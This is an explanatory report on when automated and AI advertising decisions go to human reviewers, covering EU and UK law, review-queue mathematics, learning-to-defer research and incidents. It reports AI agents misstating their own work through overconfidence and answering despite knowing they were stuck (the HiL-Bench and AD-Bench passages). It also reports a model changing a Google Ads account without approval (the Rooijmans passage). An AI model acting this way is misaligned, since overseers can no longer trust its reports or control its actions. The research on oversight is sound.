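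Under Article 22, unlike under the AI Act, adding a person can take a decision outside the rule. This gives companies a reason to appoint reviewers who merely confirm the software's decisions, so regulators ask whether the human involvement is meaningful. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applied this test to recruitment software. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision making mean for AI*, a legal commentary for employers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

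That comes close to the strict meaning of human in the loop. A platform reviewer would fail the test if they first saw the plumber's case after the suspension or couldn't keep her account open. A reviewer who has the authority but spends four seconds on each case is harder to classify. Four seconds hardly suggests the "active and genuine" involvement the commentary calls for, but the commentary gives no minimum time.

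### When the score makes the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered heavy reliance on software in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to make future payments. It argued that its scores weren't decisions, because the banks that received them decided whether to lend.

The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the Court's observation that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual never invokes it.

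An ad platform could be in a similar position to the banks if it bought fraud scores from another company and suspended nearly every self-employed advertiser with a bad score. The score supplier might then be making the decisions, even if a platform employee carried out each suspension. The judgment applies less directly when the same company runs the software and employs the reviewer, but its reasoning still makes it hard to defend a reviewer who always follows the score and examines nothing else.

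The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". Verfassungsblog notes that the Court accepted the German court's description of how banks used the scores. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous. Reviewers may follow 98% of a system's recommendations because they don't look at the cases, or because they look carefully and the recommendations are good.

### The UK's looser rule

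Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

They also changed the consequences, which the ICO describes as a shift from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). A UK platform may therefore generally let software suspend the plumber's account, but it must then tell her about the decision and let her respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, stricter limits remain for special category data, which includes health information. For most other decisions, UK law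 now resembles the DSA in that a person becomes involved after a challenge, not before the decision.

The ICO began consulting in March on its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Two competitors that both say their decisions include human review may therefore mean quite different things.

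### How the legal duties compare with companies' triggers

These laws select cases for human review mainly by the type of decision or because someone has complained. None sets a monetary threshold for review, and none requires a company to refer cases to a person when its software has low confidence. Article 14 comes closest by requiring that people be able to detect anomalies, but it lets the provider and its customers choose the warning signs.

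The difference matters for the kinds of error that the credit union or others might face:

| Case | When these laws bring in a person |
|---|---|
| The agent buys €60,000 of television time at a badly wrong price | Never |
| An ad promises a rate that few applicants can get | Only if a viewer reports it, the platform rejects the report and the viewer complains |
| The platform's software wrongly rejects the credit union's ads | Probably once the credit union complains |
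| An AI system shows the loan officer vacancy mainly to men, using their profiles | From December 2027, people must be able to notice and intervene, but nobody has to approve each ad |
| Software suspends a self-employed advertiser over her ads | After a complaint in the EU, and possibly before the suspension under the GDPR; after a challenge in the UK |
| Software approves an ad with a confidence score of 0.55 | Never because of the score |

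Consumer law may prohibit the misleading rate without requiring a person to check the ad before it runs. The oversight laws do not cover the television purchase because it mainly harms the advertiser, which can protect itself. Loeb & Loeb bases its suggested human checks on how advertisers already delegate authority to outside media agencies. This is advice on managing risk, so it can cover large purchases that the oversight laws do not.

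A complaint is a useful trigger for human review because it can expose an error that the software made with high confidence. But relying on complaints favours those who know something has gone wrong and have time to pursue it, such as an agency whose legal department can contest a rejected ad.

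## Which cases should go to a person when review time is limited?

Complaints and triggers both bring cases to reviewers without comparing the cases. That works until the queue exceeds the review capacity, which is the reviewer time available in a given period. Reviewing one case then delays another, so a company needs to estimate how much harm each review would prevent.

### What a single review is worth

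Consider first what happens if nobody checks a decision. The software is wrong with probability *p*, and an uncorrected error costs *L*, so the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A review removes only part of that loss, because the reviewer may overlook the error. If the reviewer corrects an error with probability *q*, the remaining expected loss is *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*, and the company also spends *c* on the reviewer's time. The value of the review, *V*, is the difference:

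$$V = pL - \big[\,p(1-q)L + c\,\big] = p\,q\,L - c$$

The value of a review is the chance that the software is wrong, times the loss if it is, times the chance that the reviewer corrects the error, minus the cost of the review.

Because the first three factors multiply, a case with any one of them near zero is rarely worth a reviewer's time. Each of the usual triggers covers at most one factor. A confidence score estimates 1 − *p*, and an amount limit roughly approximates *L*, but none of the usual triggers measures *q*. For example, a media buyer who sees only the agent's own summary of a $60,000 television purchase may have little chance of noticing a bad price, in which case the review prevents almost nothing despite the size of the purchase.

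### Four cases and 50 minutes

In an invented example, four cases arrive together when a reviewer has 50 minutes. The reviewer corrects 80% of errors, and the cost of review is negligible.

| Case | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Review time | Expected saving | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bid change | 0.40 | $50 | 2 minutes | $16 | $8 |
| B: shop ad | 0.20 | $500 | 5 minutes | $80 | $16 |
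| C: budget move | 0.02 | $100,000 | 10 minutes | $1,600 | $160 |
| D: health-claim ad | 0.05 | $40,000 | 40 minutes | $1,600 | $40 |

Reviewing all four would take 57 minutes and save $3,296 on average, so something has to give.

A reviewer who starts with the software's least confident decisions reviews A, B and D in 47 minutes, which leaves too little time for C. The expected saving is $1,696. Ranking by expected saving per minute instead selects C and then D, which fill the 50 minutes and raise the expected saving to $3,200. This leaves A and B unreviewed, even though the software is most likely to be wrong on those two cases. The capture rate, which is the share of all preventable harm found in the cases sent to a person, rises from 51% to 97%.

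A fixed confidence threshold does even worse here. With the 0.8 threshold in the credit union's combined rule, only A would qualify for review, because B's score is exactly 0.80. Reviewing A would save $16. The rule's spending limit would presumably also send the budget move to review, but the health-claim ad would still need its own trigger.

Sorting by possible loss alone also happens to select C and D, but it can waste review time on large losses that are very unlikely. For example, a fifth case might be a $500,000 contract renewal that takes ten minutes to check and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. Sorting by loss puts it first, although reviewing it saves only $40. After the renewal and C, 30 minutes remain, which isn't enough for D. The reviewer checks B and A instead and saves $1,736 in total.

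Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, combines the two considerations by defining decision risk as impact multiplied by one minus confidence. The framework is conceptual, and Sarker tested it only on synthetic decisions, but the reason for it is sound: decisions made with equal confidence shouldn't be treated the same when their consequences differ. With impact measured in dollars, C and D tie at $2,000 each, but a reviewer can check C in a quarter of the time D takes.

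The ranking also depends on whose losses count. Most of the $40,000 loss in case D would fall on people who believe the health claim. If the advertiser counts only its own exposure, say $2,000, the 40-minute review saves just $80, so D drops to last place and the ad would run without human review.

The formula leaves out the harm reviewers can do by overturning sound decisions. Suppose they wrongly refuse one in ten lawful health ads, and each refusal costs an advertiser $5,000 in sales. The expected cost for case D is 0.95 × 0.10 × $5,000, or $475, which cuts the value of the review from $1,600 to $1,125. D keeps its place in this example, but in a category where nearly all ads are lawful and refusals are expensive, the same correction could make review worse than no review.

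### When the simple ranking fails

Ranking by value per minute gives the best possible result if a reviewer can do part of a case for part of the benefit. Most real cases bring no benefit unless they are reviewed in full, so the ranking can leave time unused. For example, suppose the possible loss in D rose to $60,000, so that reviewing it saved $2,400, and the reviewer's time fell to 45 minutes. C would still rank first, at $160 a minute against $60 for D. That would leave 35 minutes, which is not enough for D, so the reviewer would move on to B and A and finish with $1,696 saved and 28 minutes unused. Reviewing D and B instead would fill the 45 minutes and save $2,480.

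Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, and software can solve it exactly for a short list. For a queue of several hundred short reviews, the simple ranking is good enough, because it falls short of the best choice by no more than the value of the first case that doesn't fit.

Even when the ranking selects the right cases, it can put them in the wrong order for their deadlines. Suppose the reviewer starts at 9:00, the health ad (D) goes live at 9:40, and the budget move (C) can wait until 10:00. The ranking puts C first, but a reviewer who follows it will finish D at 9:50, ten minutes after the ad starts running. Reviewing D first would meet both deadlines.

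It also treats each case as separate, although errors in automated campaigns often share a cause. If one setting produced 300 bid changes like A, either all of them are wrong or none are. Each is worth $16 to review on its own, but a reviewer who checks one and corrects the setting if it is faulty saves an expected $4,800 in two minutes. That review should therefore rank far above the budget move, yet a rule that scores changes one at a time would leave all 300 at the bottom of the list.

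### Severity-weighted queues at Meta

Social platforms have had to rank cases on a far larger scale. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. It also summarises two papers by Meta researchers, from 2021 and 2022, on choosing which posts those reviewers see. Both papers concern users' posts, not ads, and Meta may well have changed the system since.

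In the 2021 design, a review job begins when a user reports a post, when a classifier suspects a violation, or when an earlier job leads to a new one. Some borderline posts that software has already removed also go to review, depending on their type, their views and how low the classifier's violation score was, so reviewers can correct wrongful removals as well as dangerous approvals.

Each job enters one of several queues according to its attributes. Within a queue, software ranks the jobs by a "review value" based on predicted views, predicted severity and the time a review takes. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a queue that suits their language and other skills, then assigns them the top job in it. Meta could also reserve percentages of reviewer time for particular queues, to keep jobs in low-ranked queues from waiting indefinitely. The reviewer keeps or removes the post,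 passes it to another queue, or puts it back.

The 2022 paper gives a formula for what is at stake in a post, which it calls the integrity value:

$$\text{integrity value} = (\text{predicted future views} + \text{constant}) \times \text{severity}$$

With a constant of 1,000, for example, a mildly harmful post with 10,000 expected views and a severity of 0.2 scores 2,200, while a more harmful one with 500 expected views and a severity of 0.9 scores 1,350. Without the constant, the second post would score only 450, so the constant keeps severe posts from ranking very low merely because few people will see them. When a reviewer is free, the system picks the post whose estimated integrity value is changing fastest, which favours posts that are gathering views now over those that people have mostly stopped viewing.

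This is close to ranking by value per minute. Severity and views approximate the expected loss, and the 2021 review value also accounts for review time. Neither the 2021 value nor the 2022 design includes the reviewer's chance of being right. The 2022 design leaves it out because it assumes that people observe the true severity.

For ads, the weak point would be relying on view counts. The $300 fraud that imitates the credit union may reach only a few thousand people and take the savings of five of them. A queue based on views would rank it below a tasteless joke with a large audience unless its severity score were high enough to compensate. The severity scale looks like a technical setting, but choosing it is therefore a policy decision.

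### What Chow's rule and learning to defer assume

Meta ranks cases that are already in its review queues. An older line of research is about whether software should decide a case at all. Lykouris and Weng trace it to the engineer C. K. Chow, whose 1957 and 1970 studies of character recognition let a machine decline to classify a character for a fixed penalty.

Chow's rule follows from the value formula under two simplifications. Every error costs the same, and the person who takes over is always right, so *q* is 1. A review is then worth its cost whenever

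$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If an error costs $100 and a review costs $5, the software should refer every case in which its chance of error exceeds 5%. A single confidence threshold is therefore the right rule when all errors are equally expensive, but the cost of advertising errors varies widely. If a reviewer costs $1 a minute and corrects 80% of errors, reviewing the bid change in case A pays off when the chance of error exceeds 5%, while reviewing the budget move in case C pays off when it exceeds 0.0125%.

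Chow's rule also doesn't account for limited reviewer time. At $1 a minute, all four cases are worth reviewing, but they take 57 minutes and the reviewer has only 50. One remedy is to price reviewer time above the reviewer's wage, with a higher price when time is scarcer. At any price between $16 and $40 a minute, only C and D are worth reviewing, the same two cases that the ranking selected.

Learning to defer drops the assumption of a perfect reviewer. It trains the software to predict when a person would do better. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the standard objective, which training tries to make as small as possible:

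$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(1-g(x)\big)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] \;+\; g(x)\,\mathbf{1}[m(x)\neq y]\Big]$$

Here *x* is a case and *y* is the right answer. *h*(*x*) is the person's answer, *m*(*x*) is the software's, and *g*(*x*) is the probability that the software keeps the case. Each bracket marked **1** equals 1 if the answer inside it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The expression is the combined error rate of the person and the software, so the best policy gives each case to whichever is less likely to get it wrong.

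The two approaches can make opposite choices. For example, the software might misjudge 10% of Portuguese loan ads, while a reviewer with poor Portuguese misjudges 25%. Chow's rule with a 5% threshold would send those ads to the reviewer, while learning to defer would leave them with the software. On ads full of local slang, the software might err 4% of the time and the reviewer 1%. Chow's rule would then leave the ads with the software, and learning to defer would send them to the reviewer.

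To train such a system, a platform would need past cases that record both the reviewer's answer and the right answer. In ad review, the reviewer's answer is often the only one on record, so it has to serve as the right answer too. Training on those records would unintentionally bring back Chow's assumption that reviewers never err.

The standard objective also counts a $50 error and a $100,000 error equally unless an engineer adds weights. It doesn't account for the reviewer's daily workload either. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier methods assume constant human accuracy, even though people become less accurate as their workload grows.

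### Deferring to a queue that can fill up

Lykouris and Weng model a social platform whose reviewers are busy. At most one post arrives in each period, and the software decides whether to keep or remove it for the time being, whether to send it to the review queue, and which waiting post a reviewer sees next. A harmful post that stays up does damage in every period of its lifetime, and removing a harmless one also causes a loss in every period. The software's decision takes effect while the post waits for review, so the reviewer is not strictly a human in the loop, and a wrong decision does more harm the longer the post waits.

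Their rule sends a post to review if

$$\beta \, r \, \ell \;\geq\; Q$$

The left side measures the harm of leaving the post to the software, where *r* is the expected loss per period from deciding it without a person, ℓ is the post's lifetime in periods, and β is a scaling factor. *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With four types of post and a lifetime of 100 periods, the paper's formula sets β at 0.05. For a type with an expected loss of 0.8 per period, the left side is 4, so a new post joins the queue if no more than four of its type are waiting. For a type with an expected loss of 0.1, the left side is 0.5, so a new post joins only if none is waiting. The standard for escalation therefore rises automatically as the backlog grows.

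A simple example in the paper shows why fixed rules do badly. One post arrives in every period, and a single reviewer needs two periods on average to finish one. If the software decides everything, it wastes a reviewer who could have handled half the posts. If it sends everything to the reviewer, the queue keeps growing, and eventually each post is reviewed after its lifetime is over, when review can no longer prevent anything. The same problem occurs in advertising when a team doesn't get to a four-week campaign until week five.

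Lykouris and Weng also simulated a platform whose staffing fell from nine reviewers to two for the last 1,000 of every 5,000 periods. Their rule's average loss stayed close to the benchmark. Five rules that ignored the backlog did much worse, including one that adjusted to the scheduled number of reviewers.

Another difficulty is that the software learns only from the cases people review. In one of the paper's examples, text posts are harmful half the time and video posts 95% of the time, but text posts stay relevant 96 times as long. A plausible learning rule sends so many text posts to review that videos never reach a person. With no labels for videos, the software estimates their average harm at zero and leaves them all up. Because no videos are reviewed, it never gets the evidence needed to correct that estimate.

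The remedy is to set aside some reviewer time for posts that help the software learn. When the software's classification of a type of post is too uncertain, it sends one post of that type to a special queue, which reviewers clear first and which holds only one post at a time. The reviewer's label improves decisions on every later post of that type. This benefit, which the simple value formula leaves out, can make a review worthwhile even when the post itself matters little.

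The paper compares the rule's average loss with that of an idealised plan that has the same reviewer capacity but in which admitted posts never wait. It proves that the rule's excess loss over that plan grows at most with the square root of the longest post lifetime, while a fixed rule's excess can grow in direct proportion to that lifetime. If posts stayed relevant 100 times as long, the first bound would rise about tenfold and the second a hundredfold. It also proves that no deterministic rule of the usual kind can guarantee slower growth than the square root, even when the software knows the average harm of each type. When the software has to learn those averages, its loss includes an additional penalty that shrinks over time.

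This result describes growth and doesn't estimate how much harm a real platform would avoid. It also assumes that reviewers are always right, lifetimes are known, and patterns of harm don't change. The last assumption fits ad review poorly because fraudsters adapt. A platform could still use the two main ideas: a threshold that responds to the backlog and a small reserve of reviews for learning.

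### Deferral under workload limits in 2026

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that either answers a question or passes it to an expert. Passing it on is worthwhile when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the combined burden of the review and the extra waiting it causes for later questions.

In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. If the expert answered at once, the best policy would refer any question that the model had less than a 75% chance of getting right. The expert in the experiments was slower, with a 35% chance of finishing a question in any round. For this expert, the paper's formula puts the cut-off at about 69% at most, and the cut-off falls as the queue lengthens. A question that the model has a 72% chance of getting right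 should therefore go to the fast expert but never to the slow one.

Their algorithm cautiously assumes that the model is about as unreliable as the evidence so far allows, so it keeps sending unfamiliar kinds of case to the expert until the labels justify relying on the model more. If it used the average result so far instead, a few lucky answers could make it stop sending cases to the expert, and it would never get the labels needed to correct the mistake. On medical exam questions, where confidence barely tracked accuracy, a rule that treated the confidence scores as correct had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best learning rule.

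The experiments used mathematics and medical questions with known answers. The model assumes that experts are always right and that all wrong answers are equally serious. To use the method on ads, a platform would have to estimate how serious a mistake would be in each case, which is the hardest part.

Companies also have more than one kind of reviewer. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a system that learns what each human or software agent is good at while respecting a separate workload limit for each. With one shared budget, all the work could go to whoever is cheap and accurate. Separate limits prevent this, which is realistic for a company whose only lawyer has an hour a day to check doubtful interest rates in ads. According to the paper, earlier methods for handling workload limits mostly learned their rules before deployment,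 from fixed sets of past data.

The closest of these studies to ad review is *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested software at the online retailer Wayfair that decides whether a photo can serve as a product's main image. The photo must pass 11 rules, such as having no text laid over it and showing enough of the product's front. The system can use a cheap model, have the same model reason, which costs more, or send the image to a person. The target is to send at most about 20% of images to people. An image goes to a person when the system predicts that both automated options will fail, or when neither looks reliable enough. This makes sense because a person adds little to a case that a better model would have got right.

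On 1,405 test images, the system was right 69.5% of the time without human help. Accuracy rose to 82.8% when people reviewed 21.7% of the images and every reviewed image was counted as correct. Those figures imply that the reviewed images contained roughly 44% of the errors, about twice what a random selection of the same size would have caught, and that around two in five referrals were false alarms. Both estimates overstate how well reviewers would do, since real ones make mistakes.

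A much simpler rule, which sent people the images with low model confidence, reached 82.0% with a 20.0% review rate. The difference is within the margin of error, so the more elaborate system mainly saved computation. A company that already has a basic confidence rule may gain little from predicting *p* better. Better estimates of *L* could matter more, but this test couldn't measure that because it weighted every error equally. In ad review, equal weights would treat an error about a cropped logo as being as serious as an error about a fake cancer cure.

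## Which high-impact cases do the rules fail to escalate?

Ranking a review queue helps only with the cases that enter it. A serious error can stay out because the software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision, each step is too small to set off a trigger, the trigger measures something other than the harm, or circumstances have changed since someone wrote the rule.

### Confident errors

A low-confidence trigger depends on calibrated scores. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so about 90% of the decisions scored 0.9 are correct.

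For an agent that takes many steps, "correct" needs a definition. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that the score at each step should predict whether the whole task will succeed:

$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

Here *c*ₜ is the agent's confidence at step *t*, *Y* is 1 if the task succeeds in the end, and *h*ₜ is everything the agent has received, done and observed so far. This definition suits media buying. The credit union's agent might choose the wrong region early on and then enter the dates, bids and budget perfectly. If each step were scored separately, the later steps would all score high, even though the campaign was already going to waste money.

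In tests, agents have been poorly calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software repair tasks, then had the same models review the work and estimate the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average, but only 35% of its solutions worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. A 2025 study that Kaddour and colleagues cite also found that every model it tested was overconfident on coding tasks.

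In the standard review, 72% of failed tasks scored 0.7 or higher, so a rule that escalated only tasks scoring below 0.7 would have missed them. When the researchers told the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate, the share fell to 45%. That review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

If all the scores are too high, an engineer can compare them with past results and scale them down. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate, and it recommends this correction. According to the paper, the raw scores are useful for ranking cases, even though they aren't reliable as probabilities.

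The coding results are less encouraging about ranking. When one successful and one failed task were compared at random, the standard review scored the successful one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. Rescaling removed almost all of GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error, but it can't improve the order of the cases. If nearly every rescaled score is close to the true average of 35%, a threshold of 0.8 sends every case to a person, while a threshold of 0.2 sends almost none. These ranking estimates are imprecise because they come from only 100 tasks, and scores may rank other kinds of work better.

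A company might instead escalate when an agent's confidence falls during a task. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell in 97% of tasks, but it fell slightly more on average in tasks that succeeded (0.46) than in tasks that failed (0.38).

### Do agents ask for help when they need it?

An agent can also bring in a person by asking a question. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 tasks, half of them database queries and half software changes. Annotators put three to five gaps in each task, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two contradictory instructions. One query, for example, was for "quick pit stops" but didn't specify how short a stop had to be. The agent could question a simulated person, who supplied the missing information only if the question addressed one of the gaps.

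The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts and the share of gaps it resolved by asking.

| Model | Queries solved with full information | Queries solved when it had to ask | Query gaps resolved | Software tasks solved with full information | Software tasks solved when it had to ask | Software gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
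| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The fall in solved tasks is steep partly because the designers made every gap essential, so missing one usually meant failing the task. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure of judgement, and it was still low. The two GPT models rarely detected the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 detected problems more often but didn't always act on them. In 45% of one category of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A media buyer who found such a doubt in a log after launch could no longer resolve it before the ads ran.

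Many of the gaps became apparent only once the work had started. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Similarly, a person who approves a campaign brief may be doing so too early to settle questions that arise during setup.

Training can improve this. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for useful questions and penalised it less heavily for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks. Models newer than the four in the table may therefore do better.

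None of these experiments involved advertising. *AD-Bench* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 225 analysis requests from users of a working ad platform. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.7, answered 77% correctly on its first attempt, but only 61% of the hardest requests. Agents often chose a plausible tool and then gave it the wrong date range or account filter. Some answered confidently from prior assumptions without retrieving the data. The results don't include confidence scores, so we can't tell how many of these errors a threshold would have caught. But an agent that reads the wrong week's sales could easily propose a $15,000 budget move that looks sensible and gets a high confidence score.

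### Predicting failure instead of asking for confidence

A company can train separate software on past cases to predict where a model will fail, instead of relying on the model's own estimate. Lyu and colleagues tested one such system, the Differential Reasoning Router, on Wayfair's product photos. Before the test, they trained it on 6,550 photos that people had already judged and set its thresholds on another 1,403.

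In the earlier comparison, the router was barely more accurate than a rule based on the model's stated confidence. Under either method, the software was wrong on roughly 22% of the photos it did not escalate.

The router failed to escalate about 139 (47%) of the roughly 294 test photos that both automated options got wrong, and sent the other 155 to people. Lyu and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the confidence rule, so it might have missed more or fewer than the router did.

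The failures were concentrated in matters of judgement. Both options misjudged whether the product was the main focus of the photo in 17.4% of cases. On the six objective rules, such as whether the photo contained text or a person, they never both failed on the same photo. The same is probably true of ad review. Software can check whether a loan ad states an interest rate more reliably than it can judge whether the whole ad is misleading, and a misleading ad usually does more harm than a missing rate.

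Ad review would also be harder for such a predictor. It can learn only from failures that someone has discovered, and a successful fraud may never be recorded as a failure. A person can judge a product photo immediately, but the right budget decision may not be clear for days.

### Splitting a large move into small ones

A limit on each action can miss a large change made in small steps, as with the credit union's ten $20,000 purchases. Suppose a retailer lets its buying agent move up to $25,000 at a time without approval. The agent could shift $480,000 from search ads to social video in twenty moves of $24,000, none of which would need approval.

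An agent can stay under the escalation limit without trying to. Software that adjusts budgets every hour makes small changes by design, and twenty adjustments that each look reasonable can add up to a new media plan.

A cumulative limit adds the moves together. If *m*₁ is the first move, *m*₂ the second and *C* the limit, move *n* goes to a person when

$$m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n > C$$

With *C* at $100,000, the first four moves total $96,000 and go through. The fifth would bring the total to $120,000, so it has to wait.

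How many moves need approval depends on when the count restarts. If it restarts every midnight, the agent can make four moves a day and finish all twenty in five days without approval. If it never restarts, all sixteen moves from the fifth onwards need approval. If it restarts after each approval, a person reviews the fifth, tenth, fifteenth and twentieth moves. This last option seems a reasonable compromise, provided the approver sees the whole $120,000 and not just the latest $24,000.

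The company must also decide how to count reversals. If the agent moves $24,000 to video and back, then repeats both moves, the gross total is $96,000 but the net change is zero. A limit on the gross total is safer because it would trigger escalation when the agent keeps reversing itself, which may be a sign of a fault.

Popov adds that an agent must not be able to reset the count by using a new channel or handing the spending to a second agent. He also proposes a separate risk budget for each untested change. An agent might get $12,000 to try a new mix of channels and would have to pause if the evidence was late. This proposal comes from an opinion column and is untested, but it accounts for a difference in risk that a campaign-wide total misses, since spending $90,000 on one new idea is riskier than spreading it across proven channels.

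### Harm that the trigger doesn't measure

A spending trigger would miss the $300 ad that imitates the credit union, even though the ad could cost the public far more than that. Suppose it appears 30,000 times and one viewing in a thousand leads someone to pay a $200 "processing fee". Thirty people would lose $6,000 in total, twenty times the price of the ad. A hundred such ads, bought for $30,000, would cost the public $600,000, and each would still be far below any plausible spending limit.

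A real case also shows the weakness of view counts. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta Platforms Ran Hundreds of AI-Generated Child Abuse Ads* (2026), Meta's automated review failed to block more than 300 paid ads containing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which reached over 29,000 users. That is roughly 100 users per ad, so a queue ordered by audience size would have put most of these ads near the bottom. A rule based on ad category would have given them the highest priority, but only if the software had recognised their content.

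Changes to an ad's content can also do harm, even when spending stays the same. In Marketing Brew's *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026), Brie Read, chief executive of the clothing brand Snag Tights, said Meta's AI tools had altered the brand's ads without its knowledge. In another case, a tool stretched a picture for an outdoor patio company until grass seemed to grow into the patio. Customers who buy because of an altered picture may receive something different from what the ad showed.

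The advertiser's own approval gate would not have caught these changes because it holds back commands from the advertiser's staff or agent, while the platform's tools work on the ad afterward. Meta told Marketing Brew that advertisers can opt out of AI creative testing at any time, but the agency Formada Social said it had found AI features switched on again after disabling them. Advertisers can't review a version they don't know exists, yet Meta's terms of service make them responsible for reviewing what its AI produces. AdExchanger's *Meta's Slop Problem; What's A Media Buyer To Do?* reports that Meta pointed to these terms when asked about similar mistakes.

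Some altered ads may mislead more than the originals. *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), a lawsuit against Meta, alleges that a Reuters reporter tried the tools on his own ad and declined to post the results for that reason.

### When the rule or the data are out of date

Because fraudsters adapt to ad review, a compliance score calibrated on last year's ads may be badly wrong for this year's. Suppose that in spring, 50 of every 1,000 ads scored 0.95 for compliance break the rules, as the score implies. By autumn, fraudsters have learned to imitate approved ads, and 150 of every 1,000 break the rules. These ads still score 0.95, so none of the extra 100 violations reach a reviewer, and reviewers can't see the increase from their queue.

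On the buying side, people often learn important facts before those facts affect the data. Suppose the credit union's board decides on Monday to stop offering car loans in one county from Friday. The agent's data show plenty of applications from that county, so on Tuesday it proposes spending another $8,000 there, with a confidence score of 0.92. The amount is below the $20,000 limit, someone can still undo the change, and the confidence is above 0.8, so the combined rule doesn't escalate the proposal. Better calibration wouldn't help much, because a calibrated score reflects only the history available to the agent (*h*ₜ in the formula), which doesn't include the board's decision.

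Another example in AdExchanger's article comes from Jeff Eisenfeld of the agency Media by Mother, who says an agent lacks the context to tell whether a sudden jump in performance reflects a very effective ad or a fault in the measurement system. Connecting the agent to more of the company's systems could supply some of that context, but a remark made on a client call may never reach those systems.

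*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope when conditions keep changing. Fifteen models ran simulated online shops, where they had to make decisions about advertising spending and other matters while demand, costs and competitors' prices shifted and results arrived late. The shops lost money in 51% of runs. The best strategy written by experts used only information available to the agents, and it earned more than twice what the best model earned on average. The agents also had to manage stock and customer service, so changing conditions explain only part of the losses.

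### Overspending incidents

No well-documented public case appears to exist of a language-model buying agent overspending an advertiser's budget. The closest case is in *When your client lets an LLM run Google Ads*, by the consultant Nils Rooijmans. A client connected a language model to the client's Google Ads account to ask questions about performance, but the model also changed bidding targets and added keywords that no one had approved. An alert for edits by unrecognised users reached Rooijmans the next day, and he reversed the changes before they did any harm. His account is undated and promotes his alert script, but it illustrates a trigger based on who made a change, which works even if the change is small and the agent is confident.

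The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that agents are safe. Companies have little reason to publish their losses, and many agents can't yet spend money. Brinsa notes that the agents described on one industry panel mostly monitored campaigns and flagged problems.

Failures in older automated systems are better documented. On 23 April 2023, a fault caused Meta to spend many advertisers' daily budgets within hours. One advertiser normally spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday and had a daily budget cap of $50,000. By 9 a.m. the account had spent $60,000 with no recorded sales, according to AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta's Overspending Glitch*. Advertisers set such high daily caps because they relied on a separate cost cap, the most they would pay for each sale. When the cost caps failed, only the daily caps remained, and some were up to 20 times what the advertiser meant to spend.

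Even the daily cap may have worked as designed. Meta's system could exceed a daily budget by up to 25%, which made the limit $62,500 in this case. PhoneArena's *Meta's ad platform experiences huge glitch wiping out some customers' advertising budgets* reports that Meta said it had no evidence of exceeding that margin.

This case should have triggered a rule. The advertiser said that a $5,000 day would have prompted an investigation, but only after Monday's report. If the spending was even from midnight, the account passed $5,000 in about 45 minutes. An alert at that hour might have gone unread, so the advertiser needed an automatic stop. An approval gate for new purchases would not have prevented the spending, because the money went through a campaign that someone had already approved.

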